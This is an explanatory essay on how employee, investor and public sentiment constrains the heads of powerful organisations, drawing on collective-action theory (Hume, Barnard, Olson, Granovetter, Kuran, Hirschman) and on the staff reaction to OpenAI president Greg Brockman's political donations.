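# How public and employee sentiment constrains leaders of powerful organisations

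## What can constrain the head of a powerful organisation

The head of a large organisation depends on other people to carry out and pay for decisions, and they sometimes refuse. Employees of OpenAI objected after its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that backs pro-AI candidates for the US Congress. In June 2026 Brockman told staff that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time", although the fund had said that a second $25 million was coming (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026).

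Several fields study this kind of dependence. Political theorists ask why the many obey the few, economists measure what strikes and boycotts cost a firm, and management scholars look at when employees speak up and what happens to them afterwards. Many of the recent cases come from AI companies, where employees have organised over military contracts, safety and politics since 2018.

### Whose cooperation a chief executive needs

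A company's chief executive depends on five groups for what the job requires, and each group can withhold some of what it supplies.

Staff supply labour and know-how. They can resign, strike or refuse a particular project, and they can talk to journalists. They also make small decisions that no contract covers, such as how much effort to put in and whether to recommend the employer to friends. How much these actions harm the organisation depends on how hard the person is to replace, which varies widely within one company.

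Customers can constrain a leader by withholding revenue. One subscriber to a mass-market product has almost no influence alone, so customer pressure usually takes the form of an organised appeal. For instance, an online campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over Brockman's support for President Trump, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. Such an appeal costs the company little until subscribers act on it. A single large firm or ministry that declines to renew a contract may take away more revenue than thousands of individual subscribers.

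Directors, who sit on the company's board, supply approval, both for major plans and for the chief executive's continued employment.

Investors supply capital. When they sell existing shares, the company loses no money, because other investors buy them. But if enough investors sell, the share price falls, new capital becomes more expensive and employees who hold shares grow poorer. Refusing to buy new shares hurts the company more directly. Companies about to sell shares to the public for the first time therefore have particular reason to care what investors think. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) describes both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic as preparing for very large offerings.

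Governments grant organisations permission to operate and often award them contracts. They can refuse a licence, buy from a competitor, open an investigation or write a new law.

The general public is not one of the five groups because most of its members have nothing that a given chief executive needs. Public opinion reaches a company through those who do have something the chief executive needs, namely voters whom legislators want to please, graduates who might apply for a job, and shoppers. The groups also overlap. An engineer who receives part of her pay in shares is both an employee and an investor, and her two interests may conflict when colleagues propose a protest that would lower the share price.

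People in any of these groups can respond to a decision they dislike in two ways, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. Exit means leaving, as when a worker resigns, a customer stops buying or an investor sells. Voice means trying to change the organisation from within, by complaint, petition, vote or strike. Exit hurts the organisation even if nobody explains it, but the leader may never learn the reason, since a customer who cancels over politics looks much like one who cancels over the price. People who use voice give their reason, but a leader can ignore them unless they also have leverage, which is often the prospect that they will leave.

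### Hume and Barnard on consent

The idea that rulers depend on the ruled is much older than the modern company. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asked why the governed obey when they outnumber their governors and so always have force on their side. He concluded that "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion", even under despotism. A Roman emperor might drive harmless subjects like cattle, Hume wrote, but he had to lead his praetorian guard "like men, by their opinion".

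Hume used "opinion" to mean beliefs more than moods. He distinguished opinion of interest from opinions of right. Opinion of interest is people's belief that government benefits them, and that the present one does so as well as any other they could easily get. Opinions of right concern who may hold power and who may hold property. These categories apply fairly well to a company. Engineers may keep working for a chief executive because they expect to do no better elsewhere, because they accept that the directors appointed her properly, or because they think owners may do as they like with what they own. A scandal can destroy one of these beliefs without changing the others.

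Hume classed fear, with self-interest and affection, as a secondary principle that works only where some authority already exists. He argued that a tyrant's own bodily strength does not reach far, and that the rest of his power depends on what each subject thinks or presumes that others think. Similarly, a manager's threat of dismissal frightens people only if they expect the personnel department to process the dismissal and their colleagues to carry on working.

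Hume thought some people's opinions count more than others'. He considered a government very secure if a favourable opinion of interest prevailed either among people in general "or among those who have the force in their hands". On this view, a leader who keeps the loyalty of a few indispensable people can survive a good deal of dislike elsewhere. This is a reason to read polls and petitions with caution, because who is unhappy may matter more than how many people are.

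Chester Barnard, president of the telephone company New Jersey Bell from 1927 to 1948, came to a similar view as a manager. In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), he argued that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it as authoritative. In his account, subordinates accept an order only if they understand it, believe it is consistent with the organisation's purpose and compatible with their personal interest as a whole, and are able to carry it out. Employees who protest on principle are usually disputing that an order is consistent with the organisation's purpose. At OpenAI, critics on the staff can cite the company's stated mission of developing AI that benefits humanity.

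People obey most orders without consciously questioning them, and Barnard called the range of such orders the "zone of indifference". Its width depends on how far the job's inducements exceed its burdens and sacrifices. He counted pride in the work and pleasant company as inducements, along with pay. Someone who only just finds the job worth having will accept a narrow range of orders. It seems to follow that an employer can widen the zone by paying more, and that a competitor can narrow it by making a good offer, because staying then means a larger sacrifice.

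Barnard also distinguished the authority of a post from the authority that comes from a person's ability. He thought a superior with both could get people to obey orders far outside the zone. That would help explain why staff allow an admired founder liberties they would not allow a hired successor.

Critics have complained that Barnard treated power as running from the bottom up and neglected the manager's job of controlling and sometimes repressing subordinates. *The Concept of Authority*, an article on the dispute, accepts that his insistence on consent is hard to square with superiors having the last word. It tries to reconcile the two through the work of Herbert Simon, who adopted Barnard's zone and called it a zone of acceptance. On this account, people reason from different premises inside the zone and at its boundary, which leaves room for both consent and coercion. An engineer whose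 manager asks for a progress report just writes it. If the manager asks her to work on a weapon, she may start to weigh her convictions against her need for the salary, and a threat of dismissal can then decide the matter.

That amendment is compatible with the original argument and probably necessary. Neither Hume nor Barnard offered measurements, and Barnard based his conclusions about incentives almost entirely on what he saw at work. *Chester Barnard revisited*, which uses his correspondence with the economist Friedrich Hayek and others, finds that he later wrote less about authority and more about responsibility and about coordination that arises inside a firm without anyone ordering it. Barnard's book has little on customers and leaves out the executive's dealings with directors and stockholders, who have the most formal power over the post.

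### What a board, a controlling founder and a regulator can do

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors to supervise the company on their behalf. The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and approves the largest transactions. It can also dismiss the chief executive, usually by a simple majority vote. Milder measures include commissioning an outside investigation, reserving certain decisions for the board, and appointing a chair independent of management.

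No other group in a company has more formal power over the chief executive than the board. But most directors work part-time and learn about the company largely from the chief executive, who may have helped choose them. If they dismiss the chief executive, they must also find a successor whom staff and investors will accept. The board therefore needs cooperation too, and people who dislike its decision can withhold it.

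A controlling founder is someone who started the company and still holds a majority of the votes, though not necessarily a majority of the shares. Under a dual-class structure, each of the founder's shares carries more votes than each share held by other investors, and ten to one is a common ratio. At that ratio, a founder needs only slightly more than one eleventh of the shares, or about 9 per cent, for a majority of the votes. A founder with 15 per cent of the shares has roughly 64 per cent of the votes.

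A founder who controls most of the shareholder votes can replace any directors who resist. A hired chief executive can therefore lose the job whenever the founder chooses, but if the founder is also the chief executive, the board has almost no power to dismiss them. Other investors can still sell their shares, complain in public or sue over a breach of the directors' legal duties, but they cannot outvote the founder. Staff and customers also lose influence, because they can no longer hope to constrain the leader by persuading the board.

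A regulator is a public body that enforces rules on an industry, or on companies in general. It can demand documents and testimony, impose fines or ask a court to do so, and in some fields forbid a product or block a merger. Most regulators cannot dismiss a chief executive, but bank supervisors in many countries can remove managers, and US securities regulators can ask a court to bar a person from running a listed company. Investigations take time, and even one that ends without a penalty distracts senior managers and worries investors. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a group of states had begun an inquiry into possible harm to users days after OpenAI filed for its public offering.

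Governments sometimes settle for voluntary promises. Reuters reported that Brockman was one of six technology executives who signed President Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement, in which they agreed to work with "independent auditors". Such a promise can still matter if staff or journalists later hold the company to it, but a leader who breaks it faces no legal penalty.

### Sentiment, action and constraint

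Accounts of pressure on leaders often fail to distinguish between sentiment, action and constraint. Sentiment is what people feel or believe, which surveys measure imperfectly. Action is what people do together, such as signing a letter, walking out or cancelling subscriptions. Constraint is a change in the leader's behaviour that would not have happened without the pressure.

People can be discontented without acting, and they can act without constraining the leader. Nine employees in ten may dislike a policy and do nothing, because each thinks the others are content or fears for her job. Thousands may sign a petition without changing what the leader does. A leader can also be constrained without any visible action, by expecting trouble and dropping a plan before announcing it. Outsiders don't hear about those plans, and they hear little about discontent that stayed private. A collection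 of famous confrontations therefore misses cases where sentiment constrained a leader as well as cases where it failed to, and it is hard to tell from the collection alone which omission is larger.

Pressure constrains a leader if it makes the leader act differently than they would have without it. No one ever observes what the leader would have done otherwise, so researchers have to estimate it. They compare companies that faced a campaign with similar companies that did not, or run experiments that assign pressure at random. With a single case, they have to make do with plans the leader wrote down beforehand and the order of events.

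A concession is a decision that gives a campaign some or all of what it asked for, whatever the cause. A leader who cancels an unprofitable project the week after a protest has made a concession, but the protest did not constrain the leader if the project would have been cancelled anyway. A leader can also be constrained without making a concession, for example by refusing everything in a petition but quietly shelving a different project for fear of a second petition.

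The easiest way for leaders to respond to public or employee sentiment is to change what they say without changing their organisation's spending. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group formed to counter Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is". Blaettler campaigns on one side of the dispute, but what he describes is possible in any company.

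### Four questions to ask of every case

News reports often assert a cause in the headline. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) does so for the Brockman donation, and may well be right. Four questions help to test such a claim: what did people demand, what did the leader do, what else could explain the leader's action, and did the change last?

The exact demand needs to be established, because campaigns seldom want only one thing and people who know the outcome can easily misremember having asked for it. A letter or list of demands written before the decision is the best evidence. Without one, people can later exaggerate a small request. According to one employee's account in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, OpenAI staff at a tense meeting in May 2026 pressed the company to clarify its relationship with the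 fund, a much smaller request than asking its president to stop donating.

A leader's announcements should be recorded separately from the leader's conduct, because a statement of values is easy to issue, while a cancelled contract or a withheld payment leaves a trace that others can check. It also matters who acted. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that no outside political group spoke for the company, but the political money was the Brockmans' own, and only they could withhold it.

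Ruling out other causes is usually the hardest part of showing that public or employee pressure changed a leader's decision. Costs, a change in the law, a competitor's move or a different group of campaigners can all produce the decision that a protest asked for, and leaders have their own reasons to name one cause and leave out another. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, credited the Brockman decision to progressives' efforts to make the fund politically toxic, according to Common Dreams' *Stand With the People*. Timing helps to separate the possible causes. The second payment was due in the first quarter of 2026 and was already late by the May meeting, so that meeting cannot explain the original delay, although some employees had been uneasy about the donations since at least February.

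Only later evidence can show whether a change lasted, and journalists rarely go back to look. A leader can wait until attention fades, then resume the old policy under another name or hand it to a subsidiary. A successor may not feel bound by the change. Brockman's phrase "at this time" left him free to give again. As of 21 October 2026, about four months after his message, Reuters still put the couple's contribution at $25 million, while the fund was spending millions to influence at least 48 races for Congress.

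## How private discontent becomes collective action

Employees can share a complaint, know that they share it, and still do nothing. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a protest succeeds, everyone affected gains, including those who stayed away, but only the people who took part put in the effort and take the risks.

### Olson's free-rider problem

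Suppose that 1,000 employees would each gain $2,000 if management dropped a plan to cut pensions, and that joining a protest would cost each of them $50 in lost time and goodwill. If they all joined, the total cost would be $50,000 and they could gain $2 million. But one extra protester might raise the chance of success by only one percentage point, which is worth $20 to her, less than the $50 she would lose by joining. She is therefore better off hoping that others protest, and so is everyone else.

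*The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, broadly defines a free rider as anyone who receives a benefit without contributing to its cost. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, an encyclopaedia entry on his own theory, argued that small groups can escape the problem through selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. It is much easier to notice who did not sign a joint letter in a team of eight engineers than in a company of 50,000.

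Elinor Ostrom records that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Yet large groups do act, as Centola (2013) points out, in protests, social movements and election campaigns. Susanne Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, thought that many social scientists had misread Olson by treating collective action as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. She preferred to model it as a voluntary contribution, where each person has some chance of deciding the outcome.

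In Lohmann's example, any three of ten people can overturn a regime. Success is worth 1 to each of the ten. Each also has a private cost of taking part, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A person takes part if her cost is lower than the chance that she will be the decisive third participant. That chance depends on what the others do, so with the same people and the same costs, three different sets of expectations come true if everyone holds them. If everyone expects nobody to act, nobody acts. If everyone expects each of the others to act with a probability of about 3.6 per cent, they do, and the revolt succeeds about once in 200 attempts. If the expected probability is about 28 per cent, the revolt succeeds 57 per cent of the time. Lohmann accepted that crowds of many thousands are still hard to explain this way, since any one person in them is very unlikely to be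 decisive.

### Granovetter's thresholds

Lohmann's ten people decide without seeing one another, but in most workplaces people can watch what colleagues do before deciding. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will, which is the point at which the benefits of joining start to exceed the drawbacks. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers, because they have more to lose if few others strike.

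Mark Granovetter's "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978) describes 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins.

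The two crowds have average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51. An opinion survey could not distinguish them, yet all 100 people riot in the first crowd and only one does in the second. Granovetter suggested that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker. If all 100 people had a threshold of 1, they would be far more willing to riot, but none would, because each would be waiting for someone else to start.

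To work out the result for any group, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r has joined, the share in the next round is F(r), and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds are normally distributed with an average of 25. At most about six people riot while the standard deviation is below roughly 12.2, but when it passes that point the number jumps to nearly 100, even though the average threshold is unchanged.

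Chance and friendship matter too. If crowds of 100 gather at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common, about half of them will produce one rioter or none, because they happen to lack anyone with the lowest threshold or anyone with the next-lowest. People also pay more attention to their friends. Granovetter gives the example of a woman with a threshold of 50 per cent who sees 48 people out of 100 rioting. If she counts everyone equally, she stays out. But if 15 of the 20 people she knows are rioting, and she counts each friend twice, she perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins.

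A threshold describes what a person will do, which may differ from what she thinks is right. Granovetter cited interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not particularly want to break the law but would have lost status by refusing once others had begun. Similarly, some people who sign a staff letter after most of their team has signed may not agree with it, so a large number of signatures is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

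### Kuran on hidden preferences

Unlike people in Granovetter's square, who can see who has joined, employees have to guess what their colleagues think before anyone acts, and the colleagues may be hiding it. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) called this preference falsification, which means saying in public something other than what one privately wants because of the social or career consequences. When many people do it at once, this often leads to pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group hold a view and wrongly believe that most others do not.

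In Kuran's model, each person weighs reputation against integrity when choosing which side to support in public. The rewards for supporting a side grow with its size, but misstating one's own view is uncomfortable. In a simple version, both sides reward supporters in proportion to their numbers, and people care equally about reputation and integrity. Someone whose private wish for change is x, on a scale from 0 to 1, then sides with the opposition once she expects its share of support to exceed 1 − x. An employee at 0.9 needs to expect just over 10 per cent support, and one at 0.6 just over 40 per cent. Kuran also gave people different weights, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, much as Hume gave more weight to those who control the use of force.

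Discontent can grow for years without any visible effect. In one of Kuran's cases, a fifth of the population wants change as strongly as possible, but nobody publicly supports the opposition. A small rise in the support people expect the opposition to have would fade away, while a somewhat larger rise would lead everyone to support it publicly. Kuran cites Snyder and Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960.

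He used the Iranian revolution to show that even well-informed people can badly misjudge such a situation. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against the Shah from exile, told close associates that the regime would survive. In June the Shah himself still thought that the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe. Once he had fallen, people spoke freely about their grievances, and the revolution began to look inevitable.

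A chief executive who relies on staff surveys may have the same problem. If employees suspect that managers can trace their answers, the survey measures what employees think is safe to say.

### Lohmann on turnout as a signal

Protest can correct these mistaken beliefs, because people who turn up at some risk to themselves show others what they think. Lohmann's main example is Leipzig. In 1953, a revolt by 500,000 people in East Germany was violently suppressed, and the ruling party, the SED, faced no mass demonstrations for the next 36 years. According to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, about 1,200 people gathered at Leipzig's St Nicholas Church on 4 September 1989. From 25 September, residents demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

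In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann (1994) interpreted East Germany's Monday demonstrations as a cascade of information. Individual East Germans knew how bad the regime had been for them, but not how typical their experience was. They learned something about everyone else's experience from the size of each crowd, and once that information was public, the regime could not last. Lohmann counted 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991, in five cycles. The demonstrations petered out as people had less and less to learn from them.

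On this theory, turnout matters relative to what people expected. Observers learn more from a march of 5,000 when they expected 500 than from a march of 50,000 when they expected 60,000. They also learn more from a cautious person who marches for the first time than from a known dissident who would have marched anyway. A chief executive may therefore worry more about fifty signatures from long-serving managers than about two hundred from employees who regularly sign petitions.

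### Chwe on public events

Even accurate information about colleagues may not be enough for people to act together. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) gives the example of two co-workers at opposite ends of a packed bus. A mutual acquaintance on the pavement shouts an invitation to join her for a drink. Each wants to go, but only if the other does. Both may hear the shout and still stay on the bus, because neither can tell whether the other heard it. Even if one sees the other look up, he does not know whether the other knows that he heard it too.

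People who keep their discontent private lack common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Chwe argued that ceremonies, rallies and broadcasts matter largely because they create common knowledge, since each member of the audience can see that the others are receiving the same message. When employees admit to disliking a policy only in private conversations, each remains unsure what the rest know. Loud applause for a hostile question at an all-staff meeting removes that doubt in a few seconds.

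People probably don't need to think through endless layers of "I know that she knows", which answers the common objection that nobody does. Chwe notes that a circle of seats facing inwards lets everyone see that the others are paying attention. He also suggests that close-knit groups are good at acting together, even though news spreads slowly through them, because your friends in such a group tend to know one another, which gives you a better idea of what each of them knows.

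### The regime-change game

Economists have combined risk, strength and beliefs about others in a single game. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used it in 1998 to study speculative attacks on currencies. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) lists bank runs, debt crises and political change among the game's other uses. The notation here is close to that in Roldan's lecture slides, *Macroeconomic Applications of Global Games*.

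A leader has strength θ (theta) and falls if the share of people who attack is at least θ. Each attacker loses c, a number between 0 and 1, and gains 1 if the leader falls. An attacker therefore ends up with 1 − c if the leader falls and −c otherwise. Anyone who abstains gets 0 either way.

If θ lies between 0 and 1 and is common knowledge, the game has two stable outcomes. Everyone attacks because everyone expects an attack, or nobody does because nobody expects one. In an earlier version of their paper, Angeletos and colleagues stress how fragile this result is. Give people slightly different private information about θ, and a single cut-off can replace the two outcomes. Leaders weaker than the cut-off fall and stronger ones survive. The cut-off is θ* = 1 − c under the following assumptions:

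- Very many people, none of whom matters alone, decide at the same moment and have the same c.
- Only those who attack share in the gain from success.
- Each person has a private estimate of θ, equal to the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and come from the same distribution, which everyone knows.
- People have no other information about θ, so that before seeing their estimates they regard all values as equally likely.

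This follows from the reasoning of a person whose estimate leaves her exactly undecided. Everyone with a lower estimate thinks the leader is weaker than she does, and attacks. She has no idea whether her estimate is high or low compared with other people's, so she regards every share of attackers, from none to all, as equally likely. She therefore puts the chance that the share reaches θ* at 1 − θ*. She is undecided only if that chance equals her cost, c, so 1 − θ* = c, which gives θ* = 1 − c.

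Suppose taking part costs an employee the equivalent of $2,000 and success is worth $10,000 to her. The ratio of cost to benefit, c, is then 0.2, and leaders fall if their strength is 0.8 or less. If threats of dismissal raise the cost to $6,000, c rises to 0.6 and the cut-off drops to 0.4. A chief executive whom half the staff could bring down has a strength of 0.5, and so falls in the first case but survives in the second, even though the staff want the change just as much.

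The assumption that only participants gain is the hardest to accept for a workplace. It suits currency speculators, who profit from a devaluation only if they bet on it. But employees who take no part in a campaign usually get the better pension too, which was Olson's point. The formula applies to employees only if the gain is something reserved for participants, such as pride or the respect of colleagues. The game also has only two outcomes, the leader staying or falling, while most campaigns aim to change one decision.

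If everyone sees the same news about θ, and the news is precise enough compared with their private estimates, the game can again have more than one outcome, which is another reason to take public events seriously. A failed attack is also news, since it shows that the leader was stronger than some people had hoped. Angeletos and colleagues modelled people who can attack repeatedly and learn between attacks, and found that crises and quiet periods could alternate without any change in the leader's underlying strength.

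### Devices that protect the first mover

In all these accounts, people have a reason to wait. Battaglini and Palfrey, in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, point out that a person who waits can leave the burden of joining to others and also see how many of them join. But a slow start lowers everyone's expectations and can make the campaign fail. Organisers have therefore looked for ways to let people commit without going first.

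A conditional pledge is a promise to act if enough others promise the same. Suppose each person in Granovetter's second crowd, which produces a single rioter, gives a trusted organiser a binding pledge to act if the number of others acting reaches his or her threshold. The organiser then looks for the largest group whose conditions are all met. The highest threshold is 99, so if all 100 people act, each has 99 others acting too, and participation rises from one person to 100 with every condition met. Threats can also be conditional. For example, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter in November 2023 threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

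Pledges remove the fear of acting alone but do much less to prevent free riding. A person who wants to benefit without taking part can decline to pledge, or pledge to act only if an impossibly high number of others join. Organisers could require every member of the group to sign, which makes each signature decisive, but then a single refusal stops the action.

A simpler arrangement is a letter that organisers publish only once it has, say, 200 signatures, so that nobody is publicly named as one of only a few signers. The organisers still hold the names until then, and a leak would expose the earliest signers. The target has to be high enough to protect signers but low enough to reach.

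Anonymous signatures reduce the risk further, but readers learn less from them. Outsiders cannot tell whether 300 anonymous signers work at the company unless somebody trustworthy has checked. And because signing anonymously carries little risk, readers can no longer infer from a signature that the signer cares enough to take one.

Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a more formal device in *Information Escrows* (2012), with sexual harassment at work as a leading example. A victim deposits a complaint with a neutral agent, who keeps it sealed and forwards it only if someone else deposits a complaint about the same person. Suppose a manager has harassed three employees. If each has a 5 per cent chance of complaining openly and alone, the chance that at least one does is 14 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance of using the escrow, the chance that the agent receives at least two complaints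 and releases them is 50 per cent. Complaints written separately are also harder to dismiss as copies of one another. The drawback is that a victim who would have complained at once may use the escrow instead, and her complaint will stay sealed if no one else deposits one.

### How leaders respond

Leaders can use the same logic to prevent collective action, for example by hiding how many people are discontented. A chief executive can stop publishing staff surveys, replace company-wide meetings with small team meetings, or settle complaints one at a time under confidentiality clauses. Chwe observed that censors typically crack down hardest on public communication, as one would expect if they fear common knowledge more than private grumbling. But a leader who hides discontent from the staff will also have trouble seeing it, as the Shah did.

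Leaders can also increase the penalty for taking part, through dismissals, blocked promotions or threats to cancel shares. In the regime-change game, every increase of 0.1 in this penalty, c, lowers the cut-off by 0.1. The formula leaves out what people infer from the threat. In *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, Lukyanov (2025) studied a policymaker who can act in advance to make an attack less appealing. When people's private information is fairly imprecise, being able to send this signal helps a policymaker in a strong position and hurts one in a weak position. Granovetter noted that when police arrive in force, most people have more reason to go home, but some with strong convictions have more reason to stay.

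The cheapest way for leaders to prevent collective action is often to buy off the people with the lowest thresholds. In Granovetter's first crowd, removing the one person whose threshold is 1 prevents 99 people from rioting. A company might promote that person, move her to another office or pay her generously to leave, any of which costs less than improving conditions for everyone. But the company has to know who she is, and this method works badly in groups where many people are almost ready to go first.

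Concessions may fail if they come late. As the demonstrations grew in 1978, the Shah abolished the Women's Ministry and jailed some of his former ministers. Kuran doubted that any concession could have saved him by then, because nobody would have believed that he had suddenly converted to his opponents' programme. Kuran also suggested that revolutionary governments often turn on people who risked their lives for the revolution because the new leaders remember how quickly support for the old regime disappeared and fear that the same could happen to them.

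### Can these models be wrong?

The main objection to threshold models is that researchers rarely observe thresholds before people act. A theorist can therefore explain any outcome afterwards, inferring an unbroken chain of thresholds if a revolt happens and a gap in the chain if it doesn't. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) lists features of the Arab Spring that seemed to suit cascade models, including its suddenness and the lack of a strong, organised opposition early on. But an uprising can be sudden for many reasons, and a model that predicts surprises will appear to fit all of them. Kuran complained that any writer with some imagination can explain a revolution once people's grievances have come to light, but his own theory is open to much the same complaint.

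Surveys taken after a protest are limited evidence of what participants believed when they joined. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and his colleagues surveyed 1,300 citizens of Leipzig in late 1990, and a large percentage said they had believed that their own participation made a difference. Opp took this as evidence that protesters overestimate their influence. Lohmann replied that respondents already knew the revolution had succeeded, and that in game theory, too, each participant has some real chance of being decisive. Opp answered that her formal model rested on unrealistic assumptions and used no data, and the criticisms on both sides seem fair.

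The best defence of the models is that some of their predictions can be tested without knowing any individual's threshold. If the models are right, telling people how many colleagues agree with them should change what they do. A public announcement should have more effect than the same message sent to each person privately, and a guarantee against acting alone should produce more complaints. Researchers can test these predictions by randomly choosing who receives the information or the guarantee. Granovetter also said his model would be of little use if most people acted or abstained regardless of what others did.

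Granovetter reported one attempt to predict real outcomes from thresholds. David Dozier had records from 23 Korean villages of the month each woman first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. He used 18 villages to work out how women's thresholds depended on their characteristics, then predicted the results in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were less accurate than those from standard statistical methods. When they explained more than half, his predictions were far better, and many were nearly perfect. Granovetter advised caution because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their choices. Dozier also had ten years of decisions to analyse, whereas a staff revolt may last only a weekend and provide much less data.

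## Why leaders depend on their staff, and what automation changes

In August 1981 about 13,000 US air traffic controllers went on strike, although federal law prohibited it. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and dismissed the more than 11,000 who stayed out. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who kept working handled most of the flights, and the strikers did not get the pay and hours they had demanded.

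The controllers had largely managed to act together, which most discontented groups fail to do. They lost because the government could manage without them for longer than they expected. Collective action puts pressure on a leader only if the leader needs what the participants withhold.

### Power as dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more if B badly wants what A supplies, and less if B can easily get it elsewhere. On this definition, a person is powerful only in relation to particular others. If only one engineer understands her employer's training software, she has a lot of power over that employer, but perhaps none over a competitor that uses different software.

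Employees also depend on their employers. The same engineer may need her salary, a work visa and shares that she forfeits if she leaves early. If her departure would hurt the employer badly but hurt her even more, the employer will probably get its way.

Emerson described four ways for the weaker side to improve its position. It can want less of what the stronger side provides, find another supplier, join forces with others so that the stronger side has fewer alternatives, or offer the stronger side something else it values, such as status. Workers join forces when they form a union, and a company that automates their jobs is finding another supplier of labour.

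A company can quickly become less dependent on people once it has what it wanted from them. When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, the founders had an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. They chose Google partly because it agreed that an independent ethics board would govern any human-level AI that DeepMind built. The board met only once, in 2015. The founders tried to break away in 2017, but stayed after Google raised pay and share awards for them and their staff. Google had needed their consent to buy DeepMind, but after the sale it needed only their continued work, which it could secure with money.

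### Hirschman on exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman asked whether people who leave an organisation help or harm those who stay and complain. He had been puzzled that the Nigerian railways served their customers badly even though lorries competed with them for long-distance freight. He concluded that this competition had made the service worse, not better as most economists would have expected, because the customers who minded bad service most, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. The state covered the railways' losses, so the managers hardly felt the missing revenue.

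The threat of exit strengthens voice, since managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. People who do leave stop complaining, and because those who care most about quality tend to leave early, the ones who remain complain less. Hirschman thought loyalty could help by keeping people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives their complaints time to work. But managers can safely ignore people who are so loyal that they would never leave.

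Some leaders encourage exit for this reason. Hirschman pointed to Latin American governments that had long been happy to see their opponents go into exile. Some companies similarly pay critics to leave.

Hirschman returned to the subject in 1993 to explain East Germany's collapse. For decades, emigration to the West had removed many of the people most likely to oppose the regime. But in 1989 thousands left at once, openly, through Hungary. Their departure showed those at home how widespread the discontent was, and some protesters in Leipzig chanted that they were staying.

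The same distinction applies to a laboratory. If its most cautious researchers resign quietly, one at a time, the chief executive may face less opposition from those who remain. A joint threat to resign gives the chief executive a chance to respond before losing them. Around the end of 2020, several senior employees left OpenAI, and they soon founded Anthropic. Their departure left OpenAI with fewer internal critics and a new competitor, and it is hard to say whether they would have had more influence by staying.

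### When a leader concedes

A leader who refuses a demand takes a risk, while a leader who agrees to it pays a known price. Let p be the chance that people carry out their threat if the leader refuses, L the loss to the leader if they do, and C the cost of conceding. The expected loss from refusing is p × L, so the leader concedes when

p × L > C.

Dividing both sides by L gives p > C/L, so a threat works when the leader thinks the probability of it being carried out is above C/L. If the leader would lose four times as much from the threat being carried out as from conceding, that threshold is 25 per cent.

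Thresholds and common knowledge mainly affect p. Outside options, the best alternatives people have if they leave or lose their jobs, also affect it. For example, Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff in November 2023, which made their threat to leave more believable. A letter that contains no threat gives the leader no reason to expect resignations, however many people sign it.

L depends mostly on replacement cost, the money, time and output the organisation loses in replacing staff who leave. Staff who refuse to work on one project may overestimate L, because the leader can move resources to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes such a shift in computing power after the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons in August 2026. Within a week, the computing power that researchers used for one kind of training on Astra-class models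 fell by a further 59 per cent, but increased use on other models made up for about 85 per cent of the drop.

C includes the immediate loss from the concession and any further demands that the leader expects it to invite. Reagan probably worried about the example a settlement would set for other federal unions.

The following figures are invented to illustrate the condition. A laboratory has 500 researchers, 200 of whom say they will resign unless it cancels a contract that would bring in $150 million of profit. Replacing each of them would cost $2 million, mostly in delayed work, so L is $400 million. If the chief executive puts p at 0.5, the expected loss from refusing is $200 million, and the laboratory cancels the contract. With the same p, it would cancel for any group of more than 150 researchers.

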